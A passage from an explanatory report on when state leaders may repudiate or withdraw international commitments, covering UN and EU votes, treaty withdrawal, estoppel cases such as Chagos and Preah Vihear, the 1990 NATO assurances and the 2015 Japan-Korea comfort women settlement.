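The Council reaffirmed Resolution 465 again on 23 December 2016 in Resolution 2334, which stated that Israeli settlements had no legal validity. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly called for an American veto. Egypt, which had sponsored the draft, postponed the vote after Trump spoke to its president. Four other members then brought the text to a vote. The Obama administration abstained, and the Council adopted the resolution by 14 votes to none. Trump wrote on Twitter that things would be different at the UN after he took office.

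Trump was still president-elect when he objected that month and did not yet represent the state, so his objection was not a repudiation by its leadership. The American delegate had followed the instructions of the government in office. Once Trump became president, his government could speak for the United States, but it had no right to recast the vote. In December 2017 his ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, told the Council that the United States would veto Resolution 2334 if it could vote again.

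On 18 December 2017, Nikki Haley, Trump's ambassador to the UN, vetoed a draft resolution directed against his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. His government also dropped the view that Israeli settlements were in themselves contrary to international law. Security Council Resolution 2334, on which the US had abstained in 2016, remained in place, and UN officials continued to give the Council the regular reports it required.

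Resolution 2334 would now be very hard to revoke. The United States could have vetoed it in 2016, but revoking it would take a new resolution, which would need nine votes and which any other permanent member could veto.

### Milei and the Cuba vote

On 30 October 2024, Argentina voted for the General Assembly's annual resolution urging the United States to end its embargo on Cuba. The resolution passed 187 to 2, with the United States and Israel voting against and one state abstaining. President Javier Milei, who had promised to align Argentina with both countries, dismissed his foreign minister, Diana Mondino, the same day.

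The dismissal did not change the total or Argentina's recorded vote. A delegation that presses the wrong button in the Assembly can later tell the UN Secretariat how it meant to vote, and the Secretariat adds a note to the record but does not recount. A recount would not have mattered here, because one vote could not have changed the outcome and the resolution did not oblige Argentina to do anything. Milei could therefore treat the vote as a matter of policy and personnel. When the resolution came up again a year later, Argentina voted against it.

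### Austria's deciding vote

On 17 June 2024 the environment ministers of the European Union voted on the Nature Restoration Law, a regulation that requires member states to restore damaged ecosystems. Austria's minister, Leonore Gewessler of the Greens, voted for it against the wishes of Chancellor Karl Nehammer and his conservative People's Party. Her vote decided the outcome, and the regulation became binding law.

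Twenty of the 27 states, with about 66% of the EU's population, voted for the regulation. Finland, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden voted against, and Belgium abstained. Without Austria, which has about 2% of the EU's population, 19 states would have been in favour, four more than necessary, but their share of the population would have fallen to about 64%, just under the required 65%. Either an abstention or a vote against by Austria would therefore have defeated the regulation.

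Quaritsch and Nigl (2024) describe the domestic dispute in *Austria's Action for Annulment*. Austria's nine provinces are responsible for nature conservation and can bind a federal minister by issuing a uniform opinion. They rejected the draft in 2022 and again in May 2023, so Gewessler had previously abstained. On 11 June 2024 the province of Vienna came out in favour of the law, and on 16 June Gewessler announced that she would vote yes. She later told parliament that Vienna had supplied the clarification she had asked for, according to a written answer published by the Austrian Parliament.

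Before the vote, Nehammer wrote to the Belgian government, which was chairing the Council, that Gewessler was "not entitled to commit Austria to the Nature Restoration Regulation", as quoted in JURIST's *Austria to challenge new EU nature restoration law after climate minister votes* (2024). She sent her own letter saying that he had misrepresented Austrian law. The Belgian chair still counted her vote.

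This is the most difficult of these cases because Nehammer warned the other side in writing, before the vote, that his country's representative had no authority to agree. Nigeria had failed to give such a warning over the Maroua Declaration. As head of government, Nehammer also held one of the three offices, while Gewessler did not. On general principles, the other governments could not simply ignore him.

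But under article 16(2) of the Treaty on European Union, a state's vote in the Council is cast by a representative "at ministerial level, who may commit the government of the Member State". Quaritsch and Nigl argue that Gewessler, the environment minister, met this requirement whether or not she had broken Austrian law, and that any such breach would have consequences only in Austria. They add that an Austrian chancellor cannot give ministers orders, so Nehammer's letter did not bind her even in Austria. The law professor Peter Hilpold reached the same conclusion from general international law, and told European Newsroom that international decision-making would otherwise come to a standstill.

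It was also unclear whether she had broken Austrian law. Vienna's change of mind probably did not cancel the provinces' opinion, because the provinces had not formally replaced it. But Quaritsch and Nigl find persuasive the argument that the opinion no longer applied because the draft had changed substantially after May 2023. The government's constitutional lawyers disagreed. The other states could hardly have been expected to resolve the question overnight.

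### The lawsuit that Austria promised

Nehammer called the vote unlawful and promised a complaint to the EU's Court of Justice (ANSA, 2024). Unlike the Security Council, the EU has a court that can annul its legislation, so a government that disputes a vote can challenge the result there. On 27 June the constitution minister, Karoline Edtstadler, told the upper house that Austria would sue within two months of the regulation's publication (Austrian Parliament, 2024).

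The EU published the regulation on 29 July 2024, and it took effect on 18 August. It is unclear whether Austria ever filed the case. Kelemen, an expert interviewed by ARC2020, had thought the government was unlikely to pursue it very far. No court had annulled the regulation by September 2026, when APA-OTS's *Renaturierungsplan* (2026) described it as EU law in force that Austria had to implement. Filing alone would not have suspended Austria's duties, because a regulation challenged before the Court of Justice still applies unless the judges suspend it.

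The People's Party also said it would accuse Gewessler of abuse of office. Its general secretary, Christian Stocker, said she had knowingly acted against the constitution, according to The Local. Stocker became chancellor in March 2025. On 1 September 2026 a minister from his party, Norbert Totschnig, sent the European Commission the draft restoration plan that the regulation requires, meeting the deadline.

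Totschnig complied with visible reluctance. According to Groll's *Totschnig lässt EU bei Renaturierung auflaufen* (2026), the 424-page draft mainly lists measures that Austria already had. The regulation requires restoration measures on at least 30% of the affected areas by 2030 and 90% by 2050. According to News' *Renaturierung* (2026), existing programmes should cover many of the targets, but Totschnig made any further measures conditional on EU money. Gewessler, by then leader of the Greens in parliament, complained that the plan did not specify who would do what by when. The final version is due in September 2027.

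In May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court limited the regulation's immediate effect by holding that it does not apply directly when authorities decide on project permits, as the law firm Schönherr explains in *Austrian Federal Administrative Court confirms* (2025). Much therefore depends on the national plan, which the government writes. If the final plan falls short, the Commission can take Austria to court for failing to implement the regulation, and Austria could not defend itself by arguing that its minister should have voted differently.

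### What the leaders could still do

None of these leaders undid a completed vote. The practical reason is that other governments act on the result as soon as the chair announces it, and some may have made concessions to get it. If a leader could withdraw a vote the next day, opponents of any narrow result could try to reverse it by pressuring whichever government was easiest to persuade.

This finality is open to a real objection when one contested vote decides a law for the whole EU. If Gewessler had no right to vote for Austria, 26 other countries would be living under a law that never had a proper majority. That is a good reason to let a court examine the vote under the organisation's own rules, but not to let one of the governments decide the matter for itself, particularly when that government is divided.

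The best chance to prevent an unwanted vote comes before the delegate casts it. Carter could have asked to see the final text, which his national security adviser had urged Vance to arrange. Nehammer could have asked Austria's president to dismiss Gewessler when she announced her intention, although he had only a day and dismissing her would probably have ended his coalition. He did not ask after the vote either, and his party refused to support an opposition motion of no confidence in her, according to The International's *Plans for No Confidence Vote Against Climate Minister Collapse*.

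After the vote, a leader fully controls only his own state's policy. He can explain the vote, replace the minister and vote differently next time. He can also ignore the result if it was a recommendation, but he has to comply with a binding decision while he tries to have it annulled or changed.

An international body can reverse itself, but it has to vote again. In 1975 the General Assembly voted 72 to 35, with 32 abstentions, to declare Zionism a form of racism. The United States voted against the resolution and spent years trying to have it withdrawn. The Assembly revoked it in December 1991 with a one-sentence resolution, passed by 111 votes to 25.

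## When may a state take a commitment back, and does reliance by others prevent it?

A leader who accepts that a commitment binds his state may still want to end it. President Marcos kept this option open over the grounded ship Sierra Madre. Whether a state can end a commitment depends on the kind of commitment, and a state with that right must usually give notice first. Other governments may reply that they relied on the commitment. Such reliance can strengthen their case but seldom decides it.

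### Leaving a treaty

Under article 42 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can leave a treaty only as the treaty or the Convention allows. Article 54 lets a party leave under the treaty's exit clause, which most modern treaties have, or at any time if all the other parties agree. An exit clause typically requires written notice and then a waiting period, during which the state must keep performing the treaty.

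A state that withdraws from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and state the extraordinary events that led to its decision. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the withdrawal and needed only the one remaining day of notice. The other parties have never settled whether North Korea validly left.

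Under article 44, a state that uses an exit clause must leave the whole treaty unless the treaty or the other parties allow it to withdraw from only part. Under article 70, a state that leaves no longer has to perform the treaty, but it keeps the debts and other obligations that arose while it was a party. Under article 43, it also remains subject to any duty in the treaty that binds it under customary law.

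Under article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must then give at least twelve months' notice. Lawyers often cite alliances as treaties that imply such a right and boundary treaties as ones that do not.

This rule came up in August 1997, when North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's records, took the view that North Korea needed the consent of all the other parties. The committee that supervises the treaty added that the drafters had left out an exit clause deliberately, noting that they had included one in the optional protocol on individual complaints. North Korea later resumed reporting to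 the committee.

### Changed circumstances

A leader may argue that circumstances have changed so much since a treaty was signed that it should no longer apply. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this argument only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. A state cannot use the argument if the treaty establishes a boundary or if the state's own breach caused the change.

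Hungary argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed when it tried to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989. On 19 May 1992 it declared that the treaty would end six days later, citing the fall of communism, the project's reduced economic value and new knowledge about environmental damage. The ICJ rejected the argument in 1997. It found that the treaty's aims, such as producing electricity and controlling floods, did not depend on either country's political system. It also found that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, because the treaty had clauses that let the parties adapt the project.

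After that ruling, it is hard to see how an election or a change of prime minister could ever release a state from a treaty. Every government that signs a treaty knows that it will one day lose office, and its successor has the same obligations. The argument for release is stronger when the subject of the treaty has changed, but a court will still ask whether the treaty provided a way to deal with the change.

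A state that relies on article 62, or on another of the Convention's grounds for ending a treaty, must also follow the procedure in article 65. It must notify the other parties of what it proposes to do and why, and normally wait at least three months. It can go ahead if nobody objects, but if another party does, the two must look for a peaceful settlement. A government that receives a doubtful notice should therefore object promptly, because its silence may let the other side proceed.

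### Signed but not ratified

Leaving is much easier before ratification. Under article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but this duty lasts only until the state makes "its intention clear not to become a party". The Convention does not require a waiting period or a reason.

The best-known example concerns the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The United States signed it on 31 December 2000, in the last weeks of Bill Clinton's presidency. On 6 May 2002, under George W. Bush, Under Secretary of State John Bolton wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and therefore had no legal obligations arising from its signature. The press called this "unsigning", although the UN still lists the signature, with Bolton's letter in a note. The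 letter closely followed article 18 of the Vienna Convention, although the United States has never ratified that convention. Israel, Sudan and Russia later sent similar notices about the Rome Statute.

A new leader can disown a predecessor's signature on a treaty with one letter if the state has not ratified it. After ratification, such a letter can at most begin a withdrawal.

### Taking back a unilateral declaration

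The rule for unilateral declarations is shorter and less certain. Under Principle 10 of the International Law Commission's guiding principles, a state cannot revoke a binding declaration "arbitrarily". The Commission based this on the ICJ's 1974 ruling on France's nuclear tests, in which the Court found that France's promise did not leave it free to reconsider at will. The Commission inferred that a state may sometimes withdraw a declaration, and it gave an open-ended list of three factors for judging whether a withdrawal is arbitrary.

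The earlier example of the Portuguese minister's letter to Spain, which promised notice of certain AI break-ins within 72 hours, shows how the factors might apply. A court would first look for any terms in the letter about revocation. If the minister had written that Portugal could end the arrangement on six months' notice, a later government could do so without giving a reason.

The court would also consider how far Spain had relied on the promise. If Spain had closed its own monitoring unit because it expected Portugal's warnings, an overnight withdrawal would look arbitrary. A withdrawal that gave Spain a year to rebuild the unit would look much less arbitrary.

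Finally, Portugal could invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but the Commission applies the strict limits of article 62 here too. Portugal could end its commitment more easily if the two countries later concluded a treaty on the same subject, since a later treaty can replace a promise. Rodríguez Cedeño quotes the British scholar Michael Akehurst in support of this point.

Very little practice supports Principle 10. While the Commission was working on it, its chairman asked governments for examples of states revoking declarations and of how others had reacted. Rodríguez Cedeño nevertheless complained that international practice had almost no examples of what can happen to a declaration after a state makes it. He also cites the French scholar Jean Charpentier's view that unilateral commitments are about as solid as treaty commitments. That may be true of France's promise, but a court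 has more freedom in interpreting the word "arbitrarily" than in applying an exit clause with a fixed period. A government that wants to be able to withdraw should therefore include the terms for withdrawal in the declaration.

### How much notice?

A declaration accepting a court's jurisdiction is a special type of unilateral act, and judges have ruled several times on how quickly a state can withdraw one.

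In 1946 the United States accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in a declaration that it could end on six months' notice. On 6 April 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz notified the UN Secretary-General that, effective immediately, the declaration would no longer cover disputes with Central American states. The US government expected Nicaragua to sue over American support for armed rebels, and Nicaragua did three days later.

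The International Court of Justice (1984) held the United States to the six months' notice in its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The United States had argued that Nicaragua could withdraw its own declaration at once because it had no notice period, and that reciprocity gave the United States the same right. The Court replied that reciprocity applies to the commitments states have accepted, not to the formal conditions for ending them. It also doubted that Nicaragua could have withdrawn at once, because good faith requires reasonable notice even for a declaration with no time limit, and three days would not have been enough.

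Judge Stephen Schwebel, the American member of the Court, dissented. He objected that the majority enforced the notice clause in the American declaration but failed to apply a reservation in the same document that excluded certain disputes about multilateral treaties (International Court of Justice, 1984). He thought the Court might have been able to justify applying the notice clause if it had also applied the rest of the declaration.

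The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights faced a similar problem in 2016. Rwanda had made a declaration that let individuals sue it there. Victoire Ingabire, an opposition politician, had brought a case over her criminal conviction, and Rwanda withdrew the declaration days before the hearing. The protocol governing such declarations had no provision for withdrawing them.

The African Court held that Rwanda was free to withdraw its declaration because it had made it voluntarily and unilaterally. But the withdrawal would take effect only after a year, and it did not affect pending cases. The judges based the one-year period partly on article 56 of the Vienna Convention. They reasoned that an abrupt withdrawal would weaken the protection of people who had acquired a right to sue. Ingabire's case continued, and she won part of it in 2017.

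Both courts allowed the state to withdraw, but not in time to defeat a claim that another party had already brought or was about to bring. Their reasoning may not apply fully to other declarations, since courts have an interest in protecting the cases before them. Even so, if a leader revokes a promise with immediate effect, others may object that he should have given notice.

### Leaving a political commitment

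A state can legally leave a political commitment whenever it chooses. It never took on a legal obligation, so it needs no legal grounds and doesn't have to give notice. A new president can withdraw simply by announcing it, as Donald Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. If the text sets out a procedure for leaving, a state that ignores it breaks its political promise but not the law.

The other governments may still have spent money or given something up because they expected the promise to last. Their best chance of a legal remedy is estoppel, the rule that protects this kind of reliance.

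### Estoppel in the Chagos case

Before Mauritius became independent in 1968, Britain detached the Chagos Archipelago from it so that the United States could have a military base there. Mauritian ministers agreed to the detachment in 1965 in exchange for British undertakings to return the islands when Britain no longer needed them for defence, preserve Mauritian fishing rights as far as practicable, and keep the benefit of any oil or minerals for Mauritius.

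On 1 April 2010, Britain established a marine protected area around the Chagos Archipelago and banned commercial fishing there, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration (Mauritius v. United Kingdom)* (2015). Mauritius took Britain to arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Britain argued that it had never meant its 1965 undertakings to be legally binding.

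One of the tribunal's four conditions for estoppel was that the state must have made clear and consistent representations, by words, conduct or silence. Britain had done so by repeating its undertakings over several decades after 1968. The repetition mattered because Mauritius had still been a British colony when it first received the undertakings.

The representations must also have come from someone authorised to speak for the state on the subject. This was easy to show, since British ministers had repeated the undertakings themselves.

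The other state must have relied on the representations, either to its own detriment or by giving a benefit to the state that made them. The tribunal found that Mauritius had cooperated with Britain over the islands, and had held back from pressing its claim to them harder, because it expected Britain to keep its word.

Finally, the reliance must have been legitimate. Britain's argument about its intentions failed on this point because Mauritius did not have to prove that the undertakings were binding from the start. If they had been, Mauritius would not have needed estoppel, which covers statements whose legal status was originally unclear but on which another state was entitled to rely.

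The tribunal held that Britain could not deny that the undertakings bound it, and that it had created the protected area without proper regard for Mauritius's rights. The tribunal also found that the undertakings had become an international agreement when Mauritius gained independence, so the result did not rest on estoppel alone. *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration*, a journal article on the award, notes that when states adopted the law of the sea convention in 1982, few people would have predicted such a finding about a colonial-era undertaking.

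### When silence counts

A state can also lose the right to object through acquiescence, which is consent that a court infers from silence when the state would be expected to protest. The leading case is Temple of Preah Vihear, which the ICJ decided in 1962.

In 1904 France, which then ruled Cambodia, agreed with Siam, now Thailand, that their border would follow a watershed. French officers drew the maps, and one map put the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia. When the maps arrived in 1908, the Siamese interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French and asked for fifteen more copies. In 1930 he visited the temple, where a French official received him under the French flag, and Siam did not protest. A Siamese survey in the 1930s showed that the map did not follow the watershed, but Siam kept using maps that placed the temple in Cambodia. Thailand later argued that the real watershed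 put the temple in Thailand.

The Court held by nine votes to three that the temple was Cambodian. It found that Thailand, then called Siam, had accepted the map by its conduct. It added that even if Siam had not accepted the map, Thailand could no longer deny having done so, because it had benefited from a stable border for fifty years while France and Cambodia relied on the map. The second reason is close to estoppel, and lawyers cite the case for both acquiescence and estoppel.

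Silence had this effect because France had sent Siam an official map of their common border, and a government that disagreed with it would have been expected to respond. A government does not have to reply to everything another government says in public.

### A century of willingness to negotiate

Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, and it has wanted access to the Pacific ever since. In 2013 it asked the ICJ to declare that Chile was obliged to negotiate access. Bolivia cited Chilean statements going back to 1919, including President Gabriel González Videla's 1951 statement that Chile was willing "to give an ear to any Bolivian proposal". In 1975 Chile offered to discuss ceding a strip of land north of the city of Arica in exchange for Bolivian territory. Those talks ended after Peru, which had to be consulted, proposed that the three countries share sovereignty over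 part of the coast.

In *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), the International Court of Justice rejected every ground on which Bolivia claimed that Chile was obliged to negotiate. Chile had declared that it was willing to negotiate, but the Court held that this was not an undertaking to do so. The Court also held that an exchange of notes in June 1950 was not an agreement. When states make a treaty by exchanging notes, the second note usually repeats the text of the first and accepts it, but Chile's note used different words on the key point.

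Bolivia also argued that Chile had acquiesced. When Bolivia signed the law of the sea convention in 1984, it made a statement that mentioned negotiations to restore its access to the sea, and Chile did not object. The Court found that Chile did not need to respond, because Bolivia had not claimed in the statement that Chile had any obligation.

The estoppel argument failed because Chile's statements did not point to an obligation to negotiate and because Bolivia had not shown that it changed its position in reliance on them. Bolivia also argued that Chile had disappointed its legitimate expectations. Arbitrators protect such expectations when foreign investors sue governments, but they do so under treaty clauses that promise fair and equitable treatment. The Court found no general principle of this kind between states. A state therefore cannot avoid the requirements of estoppel by saying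 it expected another state to keep its word.

The ruling is in tension with the Chagos award. If the representation must itself point to an obligation, estoppel adds little to the rule on unilateral declarations and would mostly not cover the unclear statements that the Chagos tribunal wanted to protect. Bolivia had argued that the purpose of estoppel is to create obligations that do not depend on an intention to be bound. Chile did not dispute the four Chagos conditions but replied that estoppel has no role when a state plainly never intended to bind itself.

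The facts explain much of the difference. Britain had said what it would do with the islands and with Mauritian fishing rights, while Chile had said only that it was open to talks, and had held serious ones. The Court did not reject the Chagos approach, but a government that has received only a vague assurance would be unwise to rely on that approach.

### Why estoppel claims usually fail

JD Supra's *The Chagos Arbitration* notes that states have often pleaded estoppel since the Temple case but have rarely succeeded. Diplomats choose words such as "willing" and "intends" to leave room for a change of policy, so their representations are often not clear enough to support estoppel. Governments also tend to contradict themselves over several decades. In *Cameroon v. Nigeria*, Nigeria argued in 1998 that Cameroon had committed itself to settling their border dispute by bilateral means. The ICJ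 answered that estoppel would require Cameroon to have consistently made this "fully clear".

Reliance is just as hard to prove. A government seldom records that it closed an office or dropped a claim because of a particular foreign assurance, and the other side can usually suggest another motive. Bolivia, for example, had its own reasons to negotiate with Chile and would probably have done so whatever Chilean ministers had said.

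If the promise was expressly non-binding, the other government also has to explain why it was entitled to rely on it as if it were binding, since it knew when it accepted the text that the promise might not last. This seems fair between two governments with good legal advisers, which could have asked for a treaty. It is harsher on a weaker state that asked for a treaty and had to accept a non-binding promise instead. Mauritius was in a still worse position in 1965, because a colony could not conclude a treaty with the country that ruled it.

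### Whose notice counts?

A leader's power to leave a treaty may be disputed at home, for instance because parliament approved the treaty and he did not ask it before leaving. Other states normally still treat his notice as the state's own. Article 67 of the Vienna Convention requires a notice of withdrawal to be in writing. If it comes from the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister, the other parties have no right to ask for proof of authority. Article 46 lets a state plead a manifest breach of its own constitution to challenge its consent to a treaty, but the Convention has no equivalent for notices of withdrawal.

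South Africa notified the UN in October 2016 that it was leaving the Rome Statute. In February 2017 a South African court held that the notice was unconstitutional because parliament had not approved it, and ordered the government to revoke it. The government did so in March, before the notice had taken effect, as article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows. Until then the UN had treated the withdrawal as pending. The judgment stopped the withdrawal only because the government notified the UN that it was revoking the notice.

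The United States followed the same pattern in January 2026. It left the Paris climate agreement on 27 January, a year after giving notice. On 7 January President Trump had also ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and bodies, including the 1992 UN climate convention, to which the Senate had consented. American lawyers disagree about whether a president acting alone may withdraw from such a treaty, but the convention's exit clause requires only written notice and a year's wait.

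The World Health Organization was a harder case, because its constitution has no exit clause. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if it first paid its dues for the current year. The United States declared its exit complete on 22 January 2026 without having paid all its dues. The organisation replied that the notice raised issues for its governing bodies to consider. Congress had set the dues condition, so it began as American law, but it could matter internationally because the United States had told the organisation about it on joining.

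### After an unlawful repudiation

If a leader repudiates a binding commitment without a right to do so, the state is still bound by it. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that breaches an obligation must still perform it, stop the breach and make reparation for the damage. Reparation means restoring the earlier situation if possible, and otherwise paying compensation. For harm that money cannot measure, an acknowledgement or an apology may be due.

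Repudiating a treaty has legal consequences even before the state fails to do something the treaty requires. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention counts a repudiation that the Convention does not permit as a material breach. If the treaty has two parties, the other may suspend it or begin to terminate it. If it has more, the others may act by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the repudiating state. When one party's breach radically changes the position of all, as it could in a disarmament treaty, any other party may suspend its own performance. However, a state may not withdraw humanitarian protections in response to another state's breach.

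The injured state may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to another state's wrong. They must aim to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it, and they must be proportionate to the injury. The injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, and it may not use force.

In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from flying passengers to Paris with a change to a smaller aircraft in London. The United States responded by preparing to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators found that Pan Am had been entitled to change aircraft and that the American response was not clearly disproportionate.

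A state can go too far in responding to a broken commitment, as Czechoslovakia did. After Hungary abandoned the Danube project, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river's water into a canal on its own territory. The ICJ held in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that the diversion was also unlawful because it was disproportionate, depriving Hungary of its fair share of the river. The court also held that the treaty was still in force between Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited it.

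When a state repudiates a unilateral promise, the state that received it owes nothing in return that it could withhold, so it has to rely on reparation and countermeasures. Neither is available if the repudiated commitment was political.

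## What has happened when leaders repudiated earlier promises?

Most repudiated promises never reach an international court, so the consequences usually depend on how the other government responds and whether voters at home care. Four disputes since 1990 show what governments do when no court is involved. Researchers have also tried to measure the consequences, often by asking members of the public to judge imaginary leaders.

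### Baker's offer to Gorbachev

In early 1990, West Germany belonged to NATO and East Germany to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The United States wanted a united Germany to be in NATO, but it needed Soviet agreement because the Soviet Union was one of the four wartime allies that still held legal rights over Germany.

On 9 February 1990 the US secretary of state, James Baker, met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in the Kremlin. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1990), Baker said that if American forces stayed in a Germany that was in NATO, the alliance's jurisdiction and forces would not move "one inch to the east". Later in the meeting he put the offer as a question, asking whether Gorbachev would prefer a united Germany outside NATO and without American troops, or one tied to NATO with assurances that its jurisdiction would not extend eastward. He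 added that Gorbachev did not have to answer.

According to the Soviet notes in the National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker* (1990), Gorbachev told Baker that a broadening of the NATO zone "is not acceptable", and Baker answered, "We agree with that." Gorbachev also said it was too early to draw a conclusion, and nobody signed anything.

President George H. W. Bush was already moving to a different position. That same day he sent the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, a letter supporting "a special military status" for East German territory. The notes to Bush's *Draft letter from the President of the United States* (2019) show that his staff added the phrase to the final version. According to Kramer's *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009), the change came about because Bush's advisers thought it unworkable for NATO's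 jurisdiction to cover only part of a member state. Under the new formula, NATO would defend all of Germany but accept limits on troops in the east. Bush and Kohl presented it publicly on 25 February, at the news conference reproduced in the Center for History and New Media's *Joint News Conference Following Discussions With Chancellor Helmut Kohl*.

The day before, at Camp David, Bush had told Kohl, "To hell with that. We prevailed and they didn't." The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1990) shows that he was rejecting talk that Germany must not stay in NATO, and was not discussing countries further east.

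"Repudiation" is a slightly strong word for what Bush did. He replaced an offer before the other side had accepted it, as negotiators often do, and did not deny that his secretary of state could speak for the United States. Gorbachev went on negotiating, and in July he agreed that a united Germany could be in NATO. Until Soviet forces had left eastern Germany, the treaty of September 1990 barred other foreign troops and NATO-assigned German units from the area. After that, German units could be stationed there, including those assigned to NATO. The treaty did not mention NATO membership for any other country.

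### What the historians disagree about

Russian leaders have claimed since the mid-1990s that the West promised in 1990 not to expand NATO. President George H. W. Bush, Secretary of State James Baker and Bush's national security adviser all denied it. Historians now work from much the same documents but disagree about what the assurances covered and how much informal ones should count.

Kramer argues that Baker and Gorbachev were talking only about East Germany. The Warsaw Pact still existed, and no member of it had proposed joining NATO. When Gorbachev discussed Germany with his advisers on 26 January, none of them raised the possibility. No East European official suggested closer ties with NATO until Hungary's foreign minister did on 20 February, after Baker's visit. Kramer's reading requires some interpretation, because he inserts "to the GDR", meaning East Germany, in brackets into Gorbachev's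 remark about the NATO zone, while the archive's translation has no such limit.

Shifrinson (2016), in *Deal or No Deal*, accepts that the two sides never made a formal deal, but finds that American officials gave the Soviets informal assurances throughout the spring, summer and autumn of 1990. These suggested that NATO would stay where it was and that Europe's new security order would include the Soviet Union. In his view, NATO's enlargement broke the "spirit" of the negotiations. Savranskaya and Blanton (2017), in *NATO Expansion*, describe "a cascade of assurances" from several Western leaders that continued into 1991.

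Trachtenberg (2021), in *The United States and the NATO Non-extension Assurances of 1990*, also concludes that the Russian allegations are "by no means baseless". Shifrinson thinks Washington offered cooperation while quietly keeping itself free to expand its influence in Europe, but Trachtenberg does not believe the Americans meant to mislead.

Kramer is more convincing about the conversation of 9 February, in which nearly every sentence on NATO concerns Germany. The others have the stronger case about the year as a whole, because a listener can form a fair expectation from many statements that fall short of a pledge. That expectation probably would not have created a legal obligation, because Baker's offer was conditional and exploratory, and the Soviet Union then signed a treaty on the subject without asking for a wider limit.

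Moscow protested years later, when NATO prepared to take in new members. Its protests also stemmed from talks that Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had with the Americans in October 1993. War on the Rocks describes Yeltsin's public anger at President Bill Clinton in Budapest a year later, when he found that enlargement was going ahead. Clinton's government delayed some steps until after Yeltsin's re-election in 1996 and offered Russia a place in the G7. Yeltsin signed a cooperation agreement with NATO in 1997, and Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined the alliance in 1999.

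Russian leaders have cited the alleged promise to help justify the 2008 war in Georgia and their actions in Ukraine. Whether it was a cause of those actions or a pretext is disputed, and the 1990 documents cannot settle the question.

### A settlement that nobody signed

On 28 December 2015 the foreign ministers of South Korea and Japan, Yun Byung-se and Fumio Kishida, announced a settlement on the "comfort women" at a joint press appearance in Seoul. These were women and girls, many of them Korean, whom the Japanese military forced into its brothels before and during the Second World War. Japan apologised and agreed to give a Korean foundation $8.8 million, by AFP's figure, to support the survivors. South Korea agreed that, if Japan carried out its part, the issue was resolved "finally and irreversibly". The ministers read out their statements but signed no joint text.

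President Park Geun-hye's government had made the deal, and she lost office in 2017 after her impeachment. Her successor, Moon Jae-in, had campaigned to renegotiate it. That December, after an official review, he said that the deal could not resolve the issue. His foreign minister then announced that Seoul would not ask Japan to renegotiate, but would set aside its own money to match Japan's contribution. In November 2018 the government said it would close the foundation. Moon had dismantled the main part of the settlement without declaring it over, and Gulf Times called it "effectively abandoned".

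Japan protested, insisted that the settlement still stood and refused to discuss a new one. It had little else to withhold, because it had already paid. In July 2019 it restricted exports of chip-making materials to South Korea, but the restrictions followed a separate dispute about wartime forced labour, so they are not good evidence of the consequences of Moon's decision.

A group of survivors and relatives had meanwhile asked South Korea's Constitutional Court to strike down the settlement. The judges unanimously dismissed the case on 27 December 2019. According to The Japan Times (2019), they called the settlement a political deal with unclear legal power and held that it had not infringed the survivors' legal rights. The court therefore saw no need to decide whether the government had violated the constitution. Reuters' *South Korean court declines review of comfort women deal with Japan*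 reports a firmer statement from the court's president, who said that the deal, unlike a treaty, created no legal responsibilities for the government.

The survivors lost because the settlement had too little legal force to harm their rights. But their lawyers told The Korea Times (2019) that the ruling might help by giving the government room to press for a new settlement. They said the government had been calling the existing one an official agreement that it could not scrap.

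The government did not use that latitude, and the ruling did not bind Japan, just as Colombia's annulment of the Los Monjes note did not bind Venezuela. In January 2021 Moon himself acknowledged the settlement as an official agreement between the two governments. President Lee Jae-myung, from the same party as Moon, told the Yomiuri Shimbun in August 2025 that it would be undesirable to overturn what South Korea had promised as a state. Lee had criticised the settlement for years, but he opposed overturning it because he needed Japan to trust South Korea's word, not because of its legal status.

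### Three alleged promises about one ship

The Philippines ran the BRP Sierra Madre aground on Second Thomas Shoal in 1999 and has kept marines on board since. China claims the shoal and says Manila has made several promises about the ship. China has not published a signed text of any of them.

The oldest case is the alleged promise to tow away a grounded warship. China said Manila had made the promise "explicitly", according to Reuters' *Philippine President Says No Promise Made to China to Remove Grounded Warship* (2023). President Marcos denied this and said that if such a promise did exist, he rescinded it. Jonathan Malaya, an official of his National Security Council, then called on China to name the person who had made it, the Australian Naval Institute (2023) reported. China's defence ministry said the country would keep taking "necessary measures" to protect its sovereignty, according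 to BusinessWorld. The Chinese coast guard had already blocked supply boats and used water cannon against them before Marcos spoke, so his words did not start the confrontation.

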